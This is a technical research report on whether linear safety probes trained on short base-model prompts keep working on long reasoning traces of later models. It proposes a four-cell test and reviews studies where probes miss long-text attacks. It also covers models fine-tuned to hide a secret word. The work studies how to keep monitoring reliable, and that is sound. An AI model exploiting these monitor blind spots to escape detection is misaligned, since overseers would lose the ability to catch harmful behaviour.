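# Reading long chain-of-thought activations with probes fitted on short base-model text

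## What a probe reads, and how a reasoning trace differs from its training text

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a text from a language model's internal state as the model processes the text. The property may be whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse. The model computes its internal state anyway, so a probe adds little more than one multiplication per input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Outside auditors also want to carry a probe over from one model to its successor instead of building a new one for every release.

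Many probes are fitted on a model's activations on short texts, before the model has had any training in reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its own working, often thousands of words, before it answers. A probe that does well on the short texts may do badly on this working, and we can't tell why from the bad result alone.

### A probe for harmful requests

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. For one token, the sum after a given layer is a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). This vector, called the activation, is the probe's only input.

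Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted a typical harmful-request probe on XSTest, a public set of 450 short prompts, 250 of them safe and 200 unsafe. The set puts the same alarming words into both classes: "How can I kill a Python process?" stands against "How can I kill a person?" For each prompt Tsatsos took the activations of the last eight tokens at one layer and averaged them. Any rule that turns many tokens into one value for the whole text is called pooling; this is mean pooling over a short window. Tsatsos then rescaled each coordinate by its mean and spread over the training prompts and fitted a logistic regression, which yields a weight vector w and an offset b. The probe's score for an activation x is

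w·x + b

where w·x multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight and adds up the products. A higher score means "more likely unsafe". The score registers only how far x lies along w, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing it. The line from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one is the concept direction. A good w has a large component along it, though the two need not coincide.

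Layers differ in how well they separate the classes, so Tsatsos compared every layer using only the training prompts, which were split into seven groups. For each layer, Tsatsos fitted a simple probe on six groups and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until each group had been held out once, then chose the layer with the best average score. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, the chosen layer was nearly always between 17 and 19.

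A probe can rank prompts well and still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. The AUC measures ranking as the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On types of prompt held out of the fitting, the probes for four base models reached 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that used only the words reached 0.73. A monitor also needs a threshold, a score above which it flags the text, and thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public dataset. The AUC fell much less, to between 0.67 and 0.84. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes the same distinction with matched pairs of requests. A harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner on the same topic, but the scores of different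 pairs overlap, so a single threshold for all pairs still blocks harmless requests.

### From a base model to a reasoning model

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then turns it into a chat model, using example conversations and often reinforcement learning from people's ratings. There are two main ways to make a reasoning model. In reasoning RL, the model writes out its working and an answer, and training rewards it when the answer is correct. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Distillation instead trains a model to imitate working written by a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek made its distilled models this way, by training existing base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. All of these steps change the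 weights, and the activations can change with them. A frozen probe is applied to the new model with the same w, b and input rescaling as before. A refitted probe is fitted from scratch on the new model's activations.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is a model's written working on a problem. It usually appears in a thinking block enclosed by special markers, followed by the final answer (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*). Within the block, the model restates the task, starts on an approach, checks it and often drops it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identifies expressing uncertainty, backtracking and testing examples as recurring behaviours in the DeepSeek distilled models. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) includes "Wait", "Hmm" and "But" among the words that mark reflection.

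Reasoning traces vary widely in length. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet, at a low effort setting, used 755 and 1,627 output tokens on two problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition for school students. In *DoubtLess* (2026), a reasoning model averaged 3,266 thinking tokens on one AIME 2025 problem, and 13% of all its runs hit the limit of 32,768. Unsolved research problems produce longer traces. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) shows two by DeepSeek V4 Pro, a correct one of 18,599 tokens and an incorrect one of 94,254. It also reports that the model changed strategy 1.37 times per thousand tokens on average. At that rate, the longer trace would contain about 130 changes.

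### What changes when the probe meets a trace

At least six things differ between the harmful-request probe's training data and the trace of a later reasoning model.

| | Short training text | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | base model | a model trained further from it |
| Length | one question | hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens |
| Token position | the end of a prompt | anywhere from the first thinking token to the last |
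| Style | a direct request | restatement, trial steps, self-correction |
| Author | a person | the model itself |
| What the label describes | the request | the request, a passage of the trace, or the final answer |

Text length can change a pooled score even when the probe reads each token equally well. An eight-token window covers nearly all of the question about the Python process but only a thousandth of an 8,000-token trace. Averaging over the entire trace dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose that twenty tokens of harmful text score +3 each and all other tokens score −1. The mean is +1 in a 40-token text and −0.98 in a 4,000-token text, although the harmful passage and its scores are the same. Kramár and colleagues found a severe long-text failure in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long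 ones. Taking the maximum instead of the mean avoids the dilution, but every extra token is then another chance for a false alarm.

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier given only how far along the trace a passage was could partly predict which reasoning step was under way, especially for steps that tend to come at the start or end. Probes on the activations did better for every step, so they picked up more than position. Still, a probe whose output correlates with progress through a trace can be mistaken for a probe for a concept that tends to appear late.

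The prompts used to fit the probe are off-policy for the model because a person wrote them and the model only read them. A reasoning trace is on-policy because the probed model chose every token. Authorship matters because the two kinds of text may differ in style and in what precedes each token, even on the same subject.

The label is the easiest of the six to overlook. XSTest labels each request by whether a well-behaved model should refuse it. Ri and colleagues instead labelled the final answer as a refusal or a compliance, using the vote of four automatic classifiers, and did not label the trace. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) similarly instructs its automated judge not to classify the chain of thought as harmful, but to infer whether the resulting answer would be. *HarmThoughts* (2026) annotates sentences inside the trace. These labels can differ for the same trace. If a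 trace spells out a dangerous request to explain why the model will decline it, the request is harmful, the sentence that spells it out may be, and the answer is not. A probe score that rises on that sentence is right under one label and wrong under another, and changing the probe cannot settle which label its owner wanted.

A probe can be tested on a reasoning model without being tested on its reasoning trace. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) refitted a harm direction in Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on and found that the direction still distinguished harmful prompts. However, the probe read only the prompt, before the first thinking token, and the paper names reading during the trace as an open research direction.

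### A moved direction, a shifted score or a changed encoding

Suppose the harmful-request probe has an AUC of 0.90 on short prompts in the base model and 0.65 on the traces of a reasoning model trained from it. Training may have moved the concept direction, or the drop could be due only to the change in input. Because the model and the text changed together, separating these explanations requires a comparison that changes one at a time.

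The direction that separates the classes can differ between short and long text, even within a single model whose weights never change. So if a probe fails because of the longer input, that doesn't show that the concept direction stayed the same and only the scores changed.

The clearest evidence comes from conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B on yes/no questions, using the activation at the answer. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness, or one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god, and asked questions again. For each question, they measured how much higher the factual answer scored than the non-factual one. This difference stayed roughly the same on questions about basic science. On questions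 about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it turned negative, meaning the false answers now scored higher than the true ones.

Both kinds of question followed the same long conversation, so length alone cannot explain the reversal. It also does not require text the model wrote itself, since it occurred with a script written by a different model as well as with a conversation that Gemma took part in. The direction may never have represented factuality, and may instead track whichever answer the model's current role calls for. Lampinen and colleagues tried to exclude a simple form of this explanation by adding prompts to the training data that tell the model to answer everything in reverse. The reversal survived, though they still favour an explanation based on role-play. The dispute changes little for a monitor, because on either account the score's meaning changed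 while the weights stayed fixed. The experiment did not include a reasoning trace, or refit a direction inside the long conversation to show where the model then represented the distinction.

Kramár and colleagues also tested an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the pooled score. Fitted on short text, it missed 87.88% of the long attacks; with long text added to its training, it missed 1.34%. The long-text activations of the same Gemini model therefore contained the information, but the probe fitted on short text failed to use it. Because this probe contains a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight, the gain may come from better token selection as well as from a new direction. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested probes on real reasoning traces and found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the model's final answer at close to chance,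 whatever the layer or position, while attention probes succeeded. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that the direction that best promotes one concept varied so much between contexts that, in most of the models, its cosine similarity stayed below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction. But promoting a concept is a different task from reading it, and a probe might still find a common direction that works tolerably well in every context.

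Changing a model's reasoning effort can affect how well a probe performs even before the trace begins. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at the end of the prompt to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, would solve a mathematics problem. The probes' AUC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, although the model's weights were the same. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that part of the signal had become harder for a linear probe to use. The labels also changed, though, because the model solves more of the problems when it reasons longer.

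That leaves three explanations for a frozen probe's failure on traces. To distinguish them, let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The difference between their average probe scores is then w·δ.

1. *Training moved the direction.* The new weights give δ a different orientation, on short prompts as well as on traces, and w·δ shrinks. A turn need not do much harm: Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35° in distilled and instruction-tuned models, with almost no loss of AUC on short prompts.
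2. *The text shifts scores along an unchanged direction.* Length or style adds some vector s to the activations of both classes, so every score moves by w·s while δ stays as it was. If all traces shift equally, the ranking survives and only the threshold fails. If the shift varies from trace to trace, the AUC suffers too. Dilution by mean pooling belongs here as well, since each token keeps its score and only the pooled value moves.
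3. *The context changes how the concept is encoded.* The weights are the same, but δ differs between a short prompt and a trace, or between an early and a late point in one trace. Then w·δ can shrink to nothing or, as in the replayed conversations, change sign.

More than one of these may hold for the same probe. Anyone who monitors one model after another needs to know which, because the repairs have little in common. If training moved the direction, the probe can be refitted by running the old labelled prompts through the new model. If the scores shifted, w can stay, but the probe needs a new threshold, a correction for length or another pooling rule. If the encoding changed, the repair requires labelled traces, and perhaps a reader that treats different parts of a trace differently. This last repair takes the most work, because someone has to decide what the label means in the middle of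 a trace and then apply it to texts of tens of thousands of tokens. It also adds to the computing bill, which rose 22-fold for Kramár and colleagues when they added long text to the training data.

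## Separating a changed model from changed text

The harmful-request probe of the earlier example fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.65 when its model and its text changed in one step. To divide that fall between the two changes, we have to make them one at a time. Two models and two kinds of text give four combinations, and the same frozen probe scores all of them:

| | Short labelled text | The reasoning model's traces |
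|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | C |
| Reasoning model | B | D |

Cell A tests the probe in the model it was trained on, using prompts held out from its training set. Cell D is the intended use. Cell B needs only the reasoning model and the prompts from cell A. In cell C, the base model processes traces that the reasoning model has already written, without generating any text itself, while the tester records the base model's activations. This procedure is usually called teacher forcing, and it takes a single pass through the model per trace. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) measured about 319 milliseconds for one programming trace in an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU.

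Everything else stays fixed, including w, b, the input rescaling, the layer, the pooling rule, the chat formatting and the choice of tokens. Cells A and B must use identical prompts, and C and D must use identical traces. It also helps if the traces answer the same requests used in A and B. The label "harmful request" then carries over without new annotation, and neither column contains easier requests than the other. If the traces come from different requests, any difference in difficulty will look like an effect of the text. Thinking markers cause a small problem because they may be absent from the base model's training data. Leaving those tokens out of the pooled score in both C and D removes most of this problem.

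### Class separation instead of AUC

The class separation d′ is better than AUC for comparing the cells, because equal drops in AUC do not correspond to equal losses of separation. d′ is the distance between the two classes' mean scores in units of their spread.

Suppose that the scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the two means lie m apart, so that d′ = m/σ. Draw one example at random from each class and subtract one score from the other. The difference has mean m and standard deviation √2·σ, because the two variances add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Solving for d′ gives

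d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC)

If the two classes have different variances, the formula still holds with σ² as their average. If the scores are far from bell-shaped (long traces can easily produce two peaks), the AUC remains valid, but d′ is only a rescaling of it.

When the AUC is close to 1, a small drop in it can reflect a large loss of separation, measured by d′. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers d′ from 4.37 to 3.29, a loss of 1.08, while the same 0.009 fall from 0.76 lowers d′ by only 0.04. At an AUC of exactly 1, the formula gives an infinite d′, so the loss can't be calculated. With 200 examples in each class, the smallest possible drop from 1 is one misordered pair in 40,000, which still corresponds to a d′ of about 5.7.

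Probes can score perfectly on a model before and after training even when its activations have changed a lot. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained further with GRPO. Probes refitted in each model separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 trivia questions with an AUC of 1.00 in both models. But the direction between the two groups had changed substantially, with a cosine similarity between the models that averaged 0.45 over the layers. The task was too easy to reveal a loss, since even a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts reached 0.99.

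When the AUC is too close to 1 to show a decline, one option is to use a harder test set, such as XSTest, which has alarming words in both classes. The other is to compute d′ instead of the AUC, directly from the means and standard deviations of the scores.

### Dividing the loss

From here on, let A, B, C and D stand for the d′ in each cell. Then

- model effect = A − B
- text effect = A − C
- interaction = B + C − A − D

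and the three add up to the whole loss, A − D. The interaction is whatever D loses beyond the two separate effects. Rearranged as (C − D) − (A − B), it is the extra price of the new weights on traces, compared with their price on short prompts.

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Cell | AUC (invented) | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| A: base model, short text | 0.95 | 2.33 |
| B: reasoning model, short text | 0.94 | 2.20 |
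| C: base model, traces | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| D: reasoning model, traces | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Of the probe's total loss of 1.33 units, the text effect accounts for 1.14, or about 86%. The model effect accounts for 0.13, about 10%, and the interaction for the remaining 0.06. Someone who compared only A and D might have blamed the reasoning training and refitted the probe on the old prompts in the new model. On the most obvious reading, that could recover 0.13 but would leave the text effect uncorrected.

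These percentages are rough because they depend on which model is used to measure the effect of the text. In the reasoning model (B − D), the text accounts for 1.20 units, or 90% of the loss. The percentages also stop making sense when one of the effects is negative, which happens if a trace makes the concept easier to read. Reporting only the units is better in that case.

Sampling error matters more than the choice of baseline. With 100 examples in each class, the usual approximation for the standard error of an AUC implies a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 for each d′ in the table. The text effect would be much larger than that, but neither the model effect nor the interaction could be distinguished from zero. Using the same examples in each cell reduces the error in the differences, because an unusually hard prompt lowers both A and B and its effect largely cancels when one is subtracted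 from the other. To preserve this benefit, a bootstrap should resample whole requests, each with its prompt, its trace and its scores in every cell. Resampling single tokens would treat thousands of neighbouring tokens in one trace as independent evidence and greatly understate the error.

Shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, so each cell should also include the average score for harmless examples and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

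### Refitting the probe in every cell

A frozen probe can fail even when the activations still hold a clear linear signal. Researchers can check for this by fitting a new probe in each cell, with the same method and number of examples, and testing it on held-out requests. The gap between the refitted and frozen probes' scores is the performance that better weights could recover.

The probes' weight vectors can also be compared directly by cosine similarity. If the probes rescale their inputs, each weight must first be divided by the same spread as its input coordinate, or the vectors will be in different units. Even two probes fitted on different samples from the same cell will differ somewhat, especially with a few hundred examples and 4,096 coordinates, so their agreement sets the noise ceiling. This ceiling can be estimated by splitting a cell's examples into random halves, fitting a probe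 on each half, and averaging the cosine between the two probes over many splits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that probe vectors fitted on the two halves of cell A have a cosine of 0.60, those fitted on the two halves of cell B have a cosine of 0.65, and a vector from one half of A has a cosine of 0.55 with a vector from the opposite half of B. Without correction, 0.55 would suggest a rotation of 57°. Dividing it by √(0.60 × 0.65) ≈ 0.62 gives an estimate of 0.88 for the cosine without sampling noise, or about 28°. The comparison between cells must use opposite halves because A and B contain the same prompts, and shared sampling noise would make the two vectors look more alike than they are. The correction is only a guide because it assumes that the noise in the two fits is independent.

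Nabi reports no split-half figure, but does compare the difference between class means with the weights of a fitted probe as estimates of the direction within a single model. Their cosine averaged 0.85 and fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, where both estimates separated the classes almost perfectly. Two directions can therefore both separate the classes well in one unchanged model and still be some 40° apart. The cosine between the directions before and after GRPO averaged 0.45, low enough that sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference. However, Nabi did not run the old probe on the new model, and the cosine alone does not determine how much AUC that probe would have lost.

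Comparing weight vectors can also mislead, because a fitted probe's weight vector w depends on more than the concept direction δ. It also tilts away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. If traces add a new source of variation, such as how far along the trace a token lies, the refitted w will turn away from it even if δ hasn't changed. The comparison between A and C should therefore cover the class means as well as the weights. If w has turned but δ hasn't, this suggests that the text has shifted the scores, whereas a change in the direction of δ suggests that the encoding has changed.

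The main patterns and their readings are these:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| B and D fall together, C holds | high in every cell | training moved the direction |
| C and D fall together, B holds | high in every cell, δ the same in A and C | length or style shifts the scores |
| C and D fall together, B holds | high in every cell, δ differs between A and C | the context changes the encoding |
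| B and C hold, D falls | high in D | the reasoning model encodes the concept differently in traces only |
| AUC holds everywhere, false alarms rise | little to gain | a shift that a new threshold can absorb |
| D falls | low in D | no linear signal at the tokens used, or wrong labels |

A simpler test would miss the case in the fourth row. Someone who tested the probe only on the new model with old prompts and on the old model with new text would see it pass both times and might conclude that it was safe to use.

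### A low refitted score in cell D

Even if a probe fitted on the reasoning model's own traces does badly, we should conclude that the model has stopped representing the concept only after ruling out other explanations. In *Reasoning Theater*, attention probes succeeded where linear ones failed. The signal was there, but no single position carried it reliably.

Wrong labels are at least as likely. Their effect is easy to calculate when the classes are balanced and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The observed AUC is then

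AUC × (1 − 2ε) + ε

With 20% of labels wrong, a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of 0.77. This is close to the value in cell D of the invented example, though nothing is wrong with the probe. Cells C and D use the same traces and therefore the same labels, so the errors lower both AUCs, and the whole drop looks like an effect of the changed text.

Error rates of that size are realistic. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which a reasoning model backtracks, or drops one approach for another. They compared its marks with a simple search for the word "wait". GPT-4o had marked 63% of the sentences the search found, and the search found 65% of the sentences GPT-4o had marked. Checking by hand, the researchers judged about 83% of the search's hits to be real backtracking.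 Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o had put such sentences in another category, such as expressing uncertainty.

It is worth relabelling a sample of traces by hand before giving up on cell D. It also helps to run a positive control, which is a probe fitted on the same activations for something that must be there, such as whether the current sentence contains a number. If the control also fails, the activations were probably extracted incorrectly. If it succeeds and the labels are accurate, an attention probe can show whether the information sits at a few tokens and is lost when the activations are averaged. It is reasonable to suspect that the signal is absent or not linear only if the attention probe fails as well.

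### What the base model can stand in for

The traces are on-policy only in cell D, because the base model in cell C did not write them. The base model might never have written "Wait, let me check that again" and may process the sentence as unexpected text. The difference between C and D therefore combines the effect of the new weights with the effect of whether the model wrote the text. The interaction includes that difference, so it has the same problem, which more data cannot fix.

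Traces written by a third model can serve as a control because they are off-policy for both the base model and the reasoning model. The base model's score on these traces is E, and the reasoning model's is F. C − E reflects any difference in difficulty between the original traces and the third model's. D − F includes the same difference plus any effect of the reasoning model reading its own text, so (D − F) − (C − E) estimates the authorship effect. The third model should come from a different family and write traces of similar length. A distilled model's teacher is a poor choice because the distilled model learned to write like it.

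The labels can fail in C for a more basic reason, which is that some of them describe the model that wrote the trace. "The request is harmful" describes the text, so it holds whichever model reads it. But "the model is about to backtrack", "the model has settled on an answer" and "the model will refuse" describe the writer, and the base model may not be in the same state when it reads the trace. If it isn't, a low score in C doesn't show that the probe failed.

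Sometimes the tester can make a new label for the model reading the text. To find the step of a trace at which a model had settled on its answer, Parekh and Goyal cut the trace after each step, added an instruction to stop and answer, and took the earliest step from which the model answered correctly as the commitment point. A tester could repeat this with the base model reading the trace. Its commitment point may be earlier or later than the reasoning model's, or it may not have one. Each model then has a label that is true of it, but the cells in a column no longer share their labels, and this difference may account for part of the model effect on traces.

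### What published experiments fill in

Ward and colleagues recorded activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same reasoning traces, which the distilled model had written for 300 prompts. In each model they estimated a direction for backtracking at layer 10, using tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began. In this report's terms, these are refitted directions in C and D. The cosine between them was about 0.74, an angle of about 42°. Because the text was the same for both models, the difference comes from the weights and from sampling noise, but the paper doesn't report how much of it noise alone could explain.

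They then added each direction to the activations while the models were writing. In the reasoning model, the direction from the base model's activations produced backtracking about as reliably as the reasoning model's own. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The base model's activations therefore contained something useful for backtracking, even though the base model didn't show the behaviour. The same direction was a poor probe. Its score was positive across much of the trace, and high scores and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other. A direction can therefore survive training and steer the new model without being a good detector. The result comes from a single distilled model with no reasoning RL.

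In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough comparison of the effects of training and text. They examined seven models of the Qwen2.5-7B family: two pretrained, two instruction-tuned, two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained with GRPO. For every setting, they fitted a new probe for the correct answer to a problem. Each probe was nearly linear, consisting of a linear classifier and a few trained input embeddings that mark what to read.

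Training made little difference to probe accuracy before the models generated any text. On logic puzzles, syllogisms and factual questions, the best of the other six models beat the base model by less than 6 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the gap was 10.75 points for true-or-false items and 12.05 for two-choice items. The accuracy of the models' written answers on these mathematics items improved far more, by about 49 and 54 points respectively.

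On hard reasoning tasks, probe accuracy for the strong reasoning models rose during the trace. It stayed roughly level on factual questions and tended to fall on the syllogisms, where probes on the base model's activations were already almost perfectly accurate. The text a model writes can therefore raise or lower probe accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also had models read reasoning traces written by other models. When the instruction-tuned model read traces from the base model or a distilled one, its probe accuracy followed the curve of the model that wrote them more closely than the curve for its own traces. Probe accuracy for the base model was also higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces than on its own. Rows of dots, the problem statement repeated up to five times, and traces for an unrelated problem did not raise accuracy, so extra length and computation could not explain the rise. Accuracy depended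 mostly on the content of the text and little on the weights of the model reading it.

These results are only partly encouraging for a harmful-request probe. Working on a problem gradually uncovers the answer, so a trace adds the information these probes were fitted to detect, but it adds nothing comparable about whether the original request was harmful. Because the researchers refitted every probe, their results show how much a probe could recover in each setting, but not whether one fixed set of weights would have recovered it. They also cut the text off at 5,120 tokens, before many traces end.

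*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) uses frozen probes in a full grid, though its main subject is language models trained to describe another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret. The four copies for each word differed in how firmly they refused to reveal it and in whether their training included ordinary conversations. The researchers took activations under several kinds of prompt. One asked for a hint, another tried to extract the word, a third had the model give a fixed neutral reply such as "I understand", and a fourth asked it to think about the word without revealing it.

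Two levels of refusal, two training mixtures and these four kinds of prompt make 16 conditions. At each of four layers, Bersia and Gaintseva trained a linear probe for the secret word in each condition and tested it in the other 15, giving 240 pairs per layer. They report strong transfer between conditions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a related test within single conditions, with the original model as a sixth class, accuracy was above 98% throughout.

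The design is the four-cell test on a larger scale, with changes of model and changes of text in one matrix. Its evidence on reasoning traces is slight, because the "think" condition ran with the model's thinking mode off and allowed at most 80 new tokens. The labels also have a flaw that anyone reusing the design should avoid. Within one level of refusal and one mixture, each secret word belongs to exactly one fine-tuned copy, so a probe trained on hints and tested on thinking prompts can succeed by recognising the copy without reading the word. Transfer between firm and lenient copies is better evidence because the probe has not seen the test copies, although they were fine-tuned on overlapping data. The authors make a similar point about their within-condition scores, which came from splits that put the same copies in both the training and test sets.

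For models trained with reasoning RL, the parts of this comparison exist only in separate studies. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they were trained with GRPO to play noughts and crosses. Training changed which features dominated in the middle layers, but neither added nor removed information about the probed concepts. Like Nabi, this study read activations at the end of the prompt, so both are evidence about the short-text column. The paper lists as a limitation that reading activations there could miss circuits that form only while the model is writing a trace.

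Parekh and Goyal cover the other column. They trained an attention probe to detect steps written after the model had settled on its answer, then used its score during GRPO to withhold reward from padded traces. Throughout training, they ran the changing model's traces through a frozen copy of the starting model, as in cell C. On programming problems, the original probe flagged 26.7% of the traces from ordinary GRPO and 7.6% of those from training with the filter. A new probe fitted on the trained model flagged 29.0% and 6.9%. With 131 problems, the differences between the two probes are well within sampling error.

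So the overall rates agreed whichever model read the traces, but the two probes may not have flagged the same traces. The old probe also never read the trained model's own activations, which a frozen score in D requires. The frozen probe's AUC on the copy's activations was 1.000 before, during and after training, so this measure could again miss a moderate loss. The starting model was already a reasoning model, distilled from R1, so the experiment covers a much smaller change than one that starts from a base model.

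As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested one frozen linear probe in all four cells for an RL-trained reasoning model, although a recent preprint could easily have gone unnoticed. Tsatsos's work with distilled and instruction-tuned models is the closest for a frozen probe on short text, and the AUC hardly fell there. Parekh and Goyal have released their probe weights and traces, which are enough for others to rebuild cell C, but their list of released material does not include the trained models needed for cell D.

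## Testing whether training moved the concept direction

Cells A and B contain the same short prompts, so any difference between them comes from the new weights. This is also the easier half of the four-cell test, because it needs no traces or new labels. For the harmful-request probe, it means running 450 short prompts through two models.

The comparison measures the frozen probe's score in the new model, the refitted probe's score there, and the angle between the two models' concept directions. The angle is the easiest to report, but it poorly predicts how much the frozen probe's score drops.

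### Running the comparison

Tsatsos matched the two cells closely. The models in each family split text into identical tokens, and every prompt went in as raw text, with no chat template and no start token. A template would have put formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where this probe reads. The drawback is that the chat models ran outside the format their developers had trained them on.

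A frozen probe must also keep its old input rescaling. Rescaling the new activations by their own means and spreads adapts the probe to the new model, because it shifts the probe's offset to follow the new average and changes the effective size of each weight. That may be a sensible repair, but it hides the drop in performance that the test should measure.

The refitted probe uses the same layer, training prompts and held-out groups as the frozen probe. The share kept is the frozen probe's d′ divided by the refitted probe's d′, which is the fraction of the separation available in the new model that the old weights still capture. The tester also computes the class-mean difference in each model, δ_A and δ_B, and the angle θ between them.

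### How much a rotation should cost

Suppose that in both models, each class's activations follow a Gaussian distribution around the class mean, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The best weight vector for the base model then points along δ_A.

In the new model, the frozen probe's mean scores for the two classes differ by

w·δ_B = |w| |δ_B| cos θ

Because the activations in each class vary equally in every direction, the scores within a class have a standard deviation of σ|w| for any direction of w. Dividing the gap between the class mean scores by this standard deviation gives the frozen probe a d′ of |δ_B| cos θ / σ. A refitted probe points along δ_B, so its d′ is |δ_B| / σ. The frozen probe therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the refitted probe's d′.

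Small angles therefore reduce the separation only slightly. A turn of 17° leaves 96% of it, 35° leaves 82%, and 60° leaves half. If a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.93, the frozen probe should have an AUC of 0.89 after a turn of 35° and 0.77 after 60°.

A direction can also turn without changing any score, because w·x stays the same when an activation moves at right angles to w. In a 4,096-dimensional space, activations can move in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the space spanned by these directions the probe-invisible subspace.

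For example, suppose that training doesn't move the safe prompts but moves every unsafe prompt by the same vector u, which is at right angles to w and 0.7 times as long as δ_A. This turns the concept direction by 35°. Because w·u is zero, the frozen probe gives every prompt the same score as before, so the AUC and the false-alarm rate don't change. The share kept still drops to 82%, because a refitted probe can also use u to separate the classes better than before. The share kept therefore measures what refitting would gain, and only A − B shows whether the monitor got worse.

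Real clouds are not round. Suppose instead that both classes in the new model have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The best refitted weights w_B are then proportional to Σ⁻¹δ_B, so δ_B is proportional to Σw_B, and the share kept becomes

(w·Σw_B) / √((w·Σw)(w_B·Σw_B))

The fraction of the separation that the old weights keep equals the correlation between the frozen and refitted probes' scores among prompts of the same class. If activations within each class vary equally in all directions, this correlation is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two probes' weight vectors. Measuring it requires only both scores for each held-out prompt. If the scores correlate at 0.95 within a class, the old weights keep about 95% of the separation, whatever the angle. This result assumes that the refitted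 probe is the best linear one, and fitting it on a few hundred examples doesn't guarantee this.

Some evidence suggests that weighting by covariance matters in practice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns moving truth probes between tasks within a model, cites earlier work in which the plain cosine between two probes' directions correlated only moderately (r = 0.59) with AUC on the other task. A cosine weighted by covariance predicted that AUC almost perfectly.

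### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos tested four base models, each with two successors: the reasoning model DeepSeek distilled from it and the chat model its own developer released. The table shows the XSTest results, averaged over eight held-out groups of prompts.

| Base model (AUC in A) | Successor | Frozen AUC in B | Refitted AUC in B | θ | cos θ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
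| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 82% | 98% |
| | chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 83% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 82% | 88% |
| | chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 86% | 92% |
| | chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 86% | 95% |
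| | chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 96% | 99% |

The concept direction turned by 17° to 35°, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC. In the distilled models, the direction turned by 30.5° to 35.1° and AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. The two smallest turns, both about 17°, were in chat models, and AUC rose by 0.027 and 0.006 in those two.

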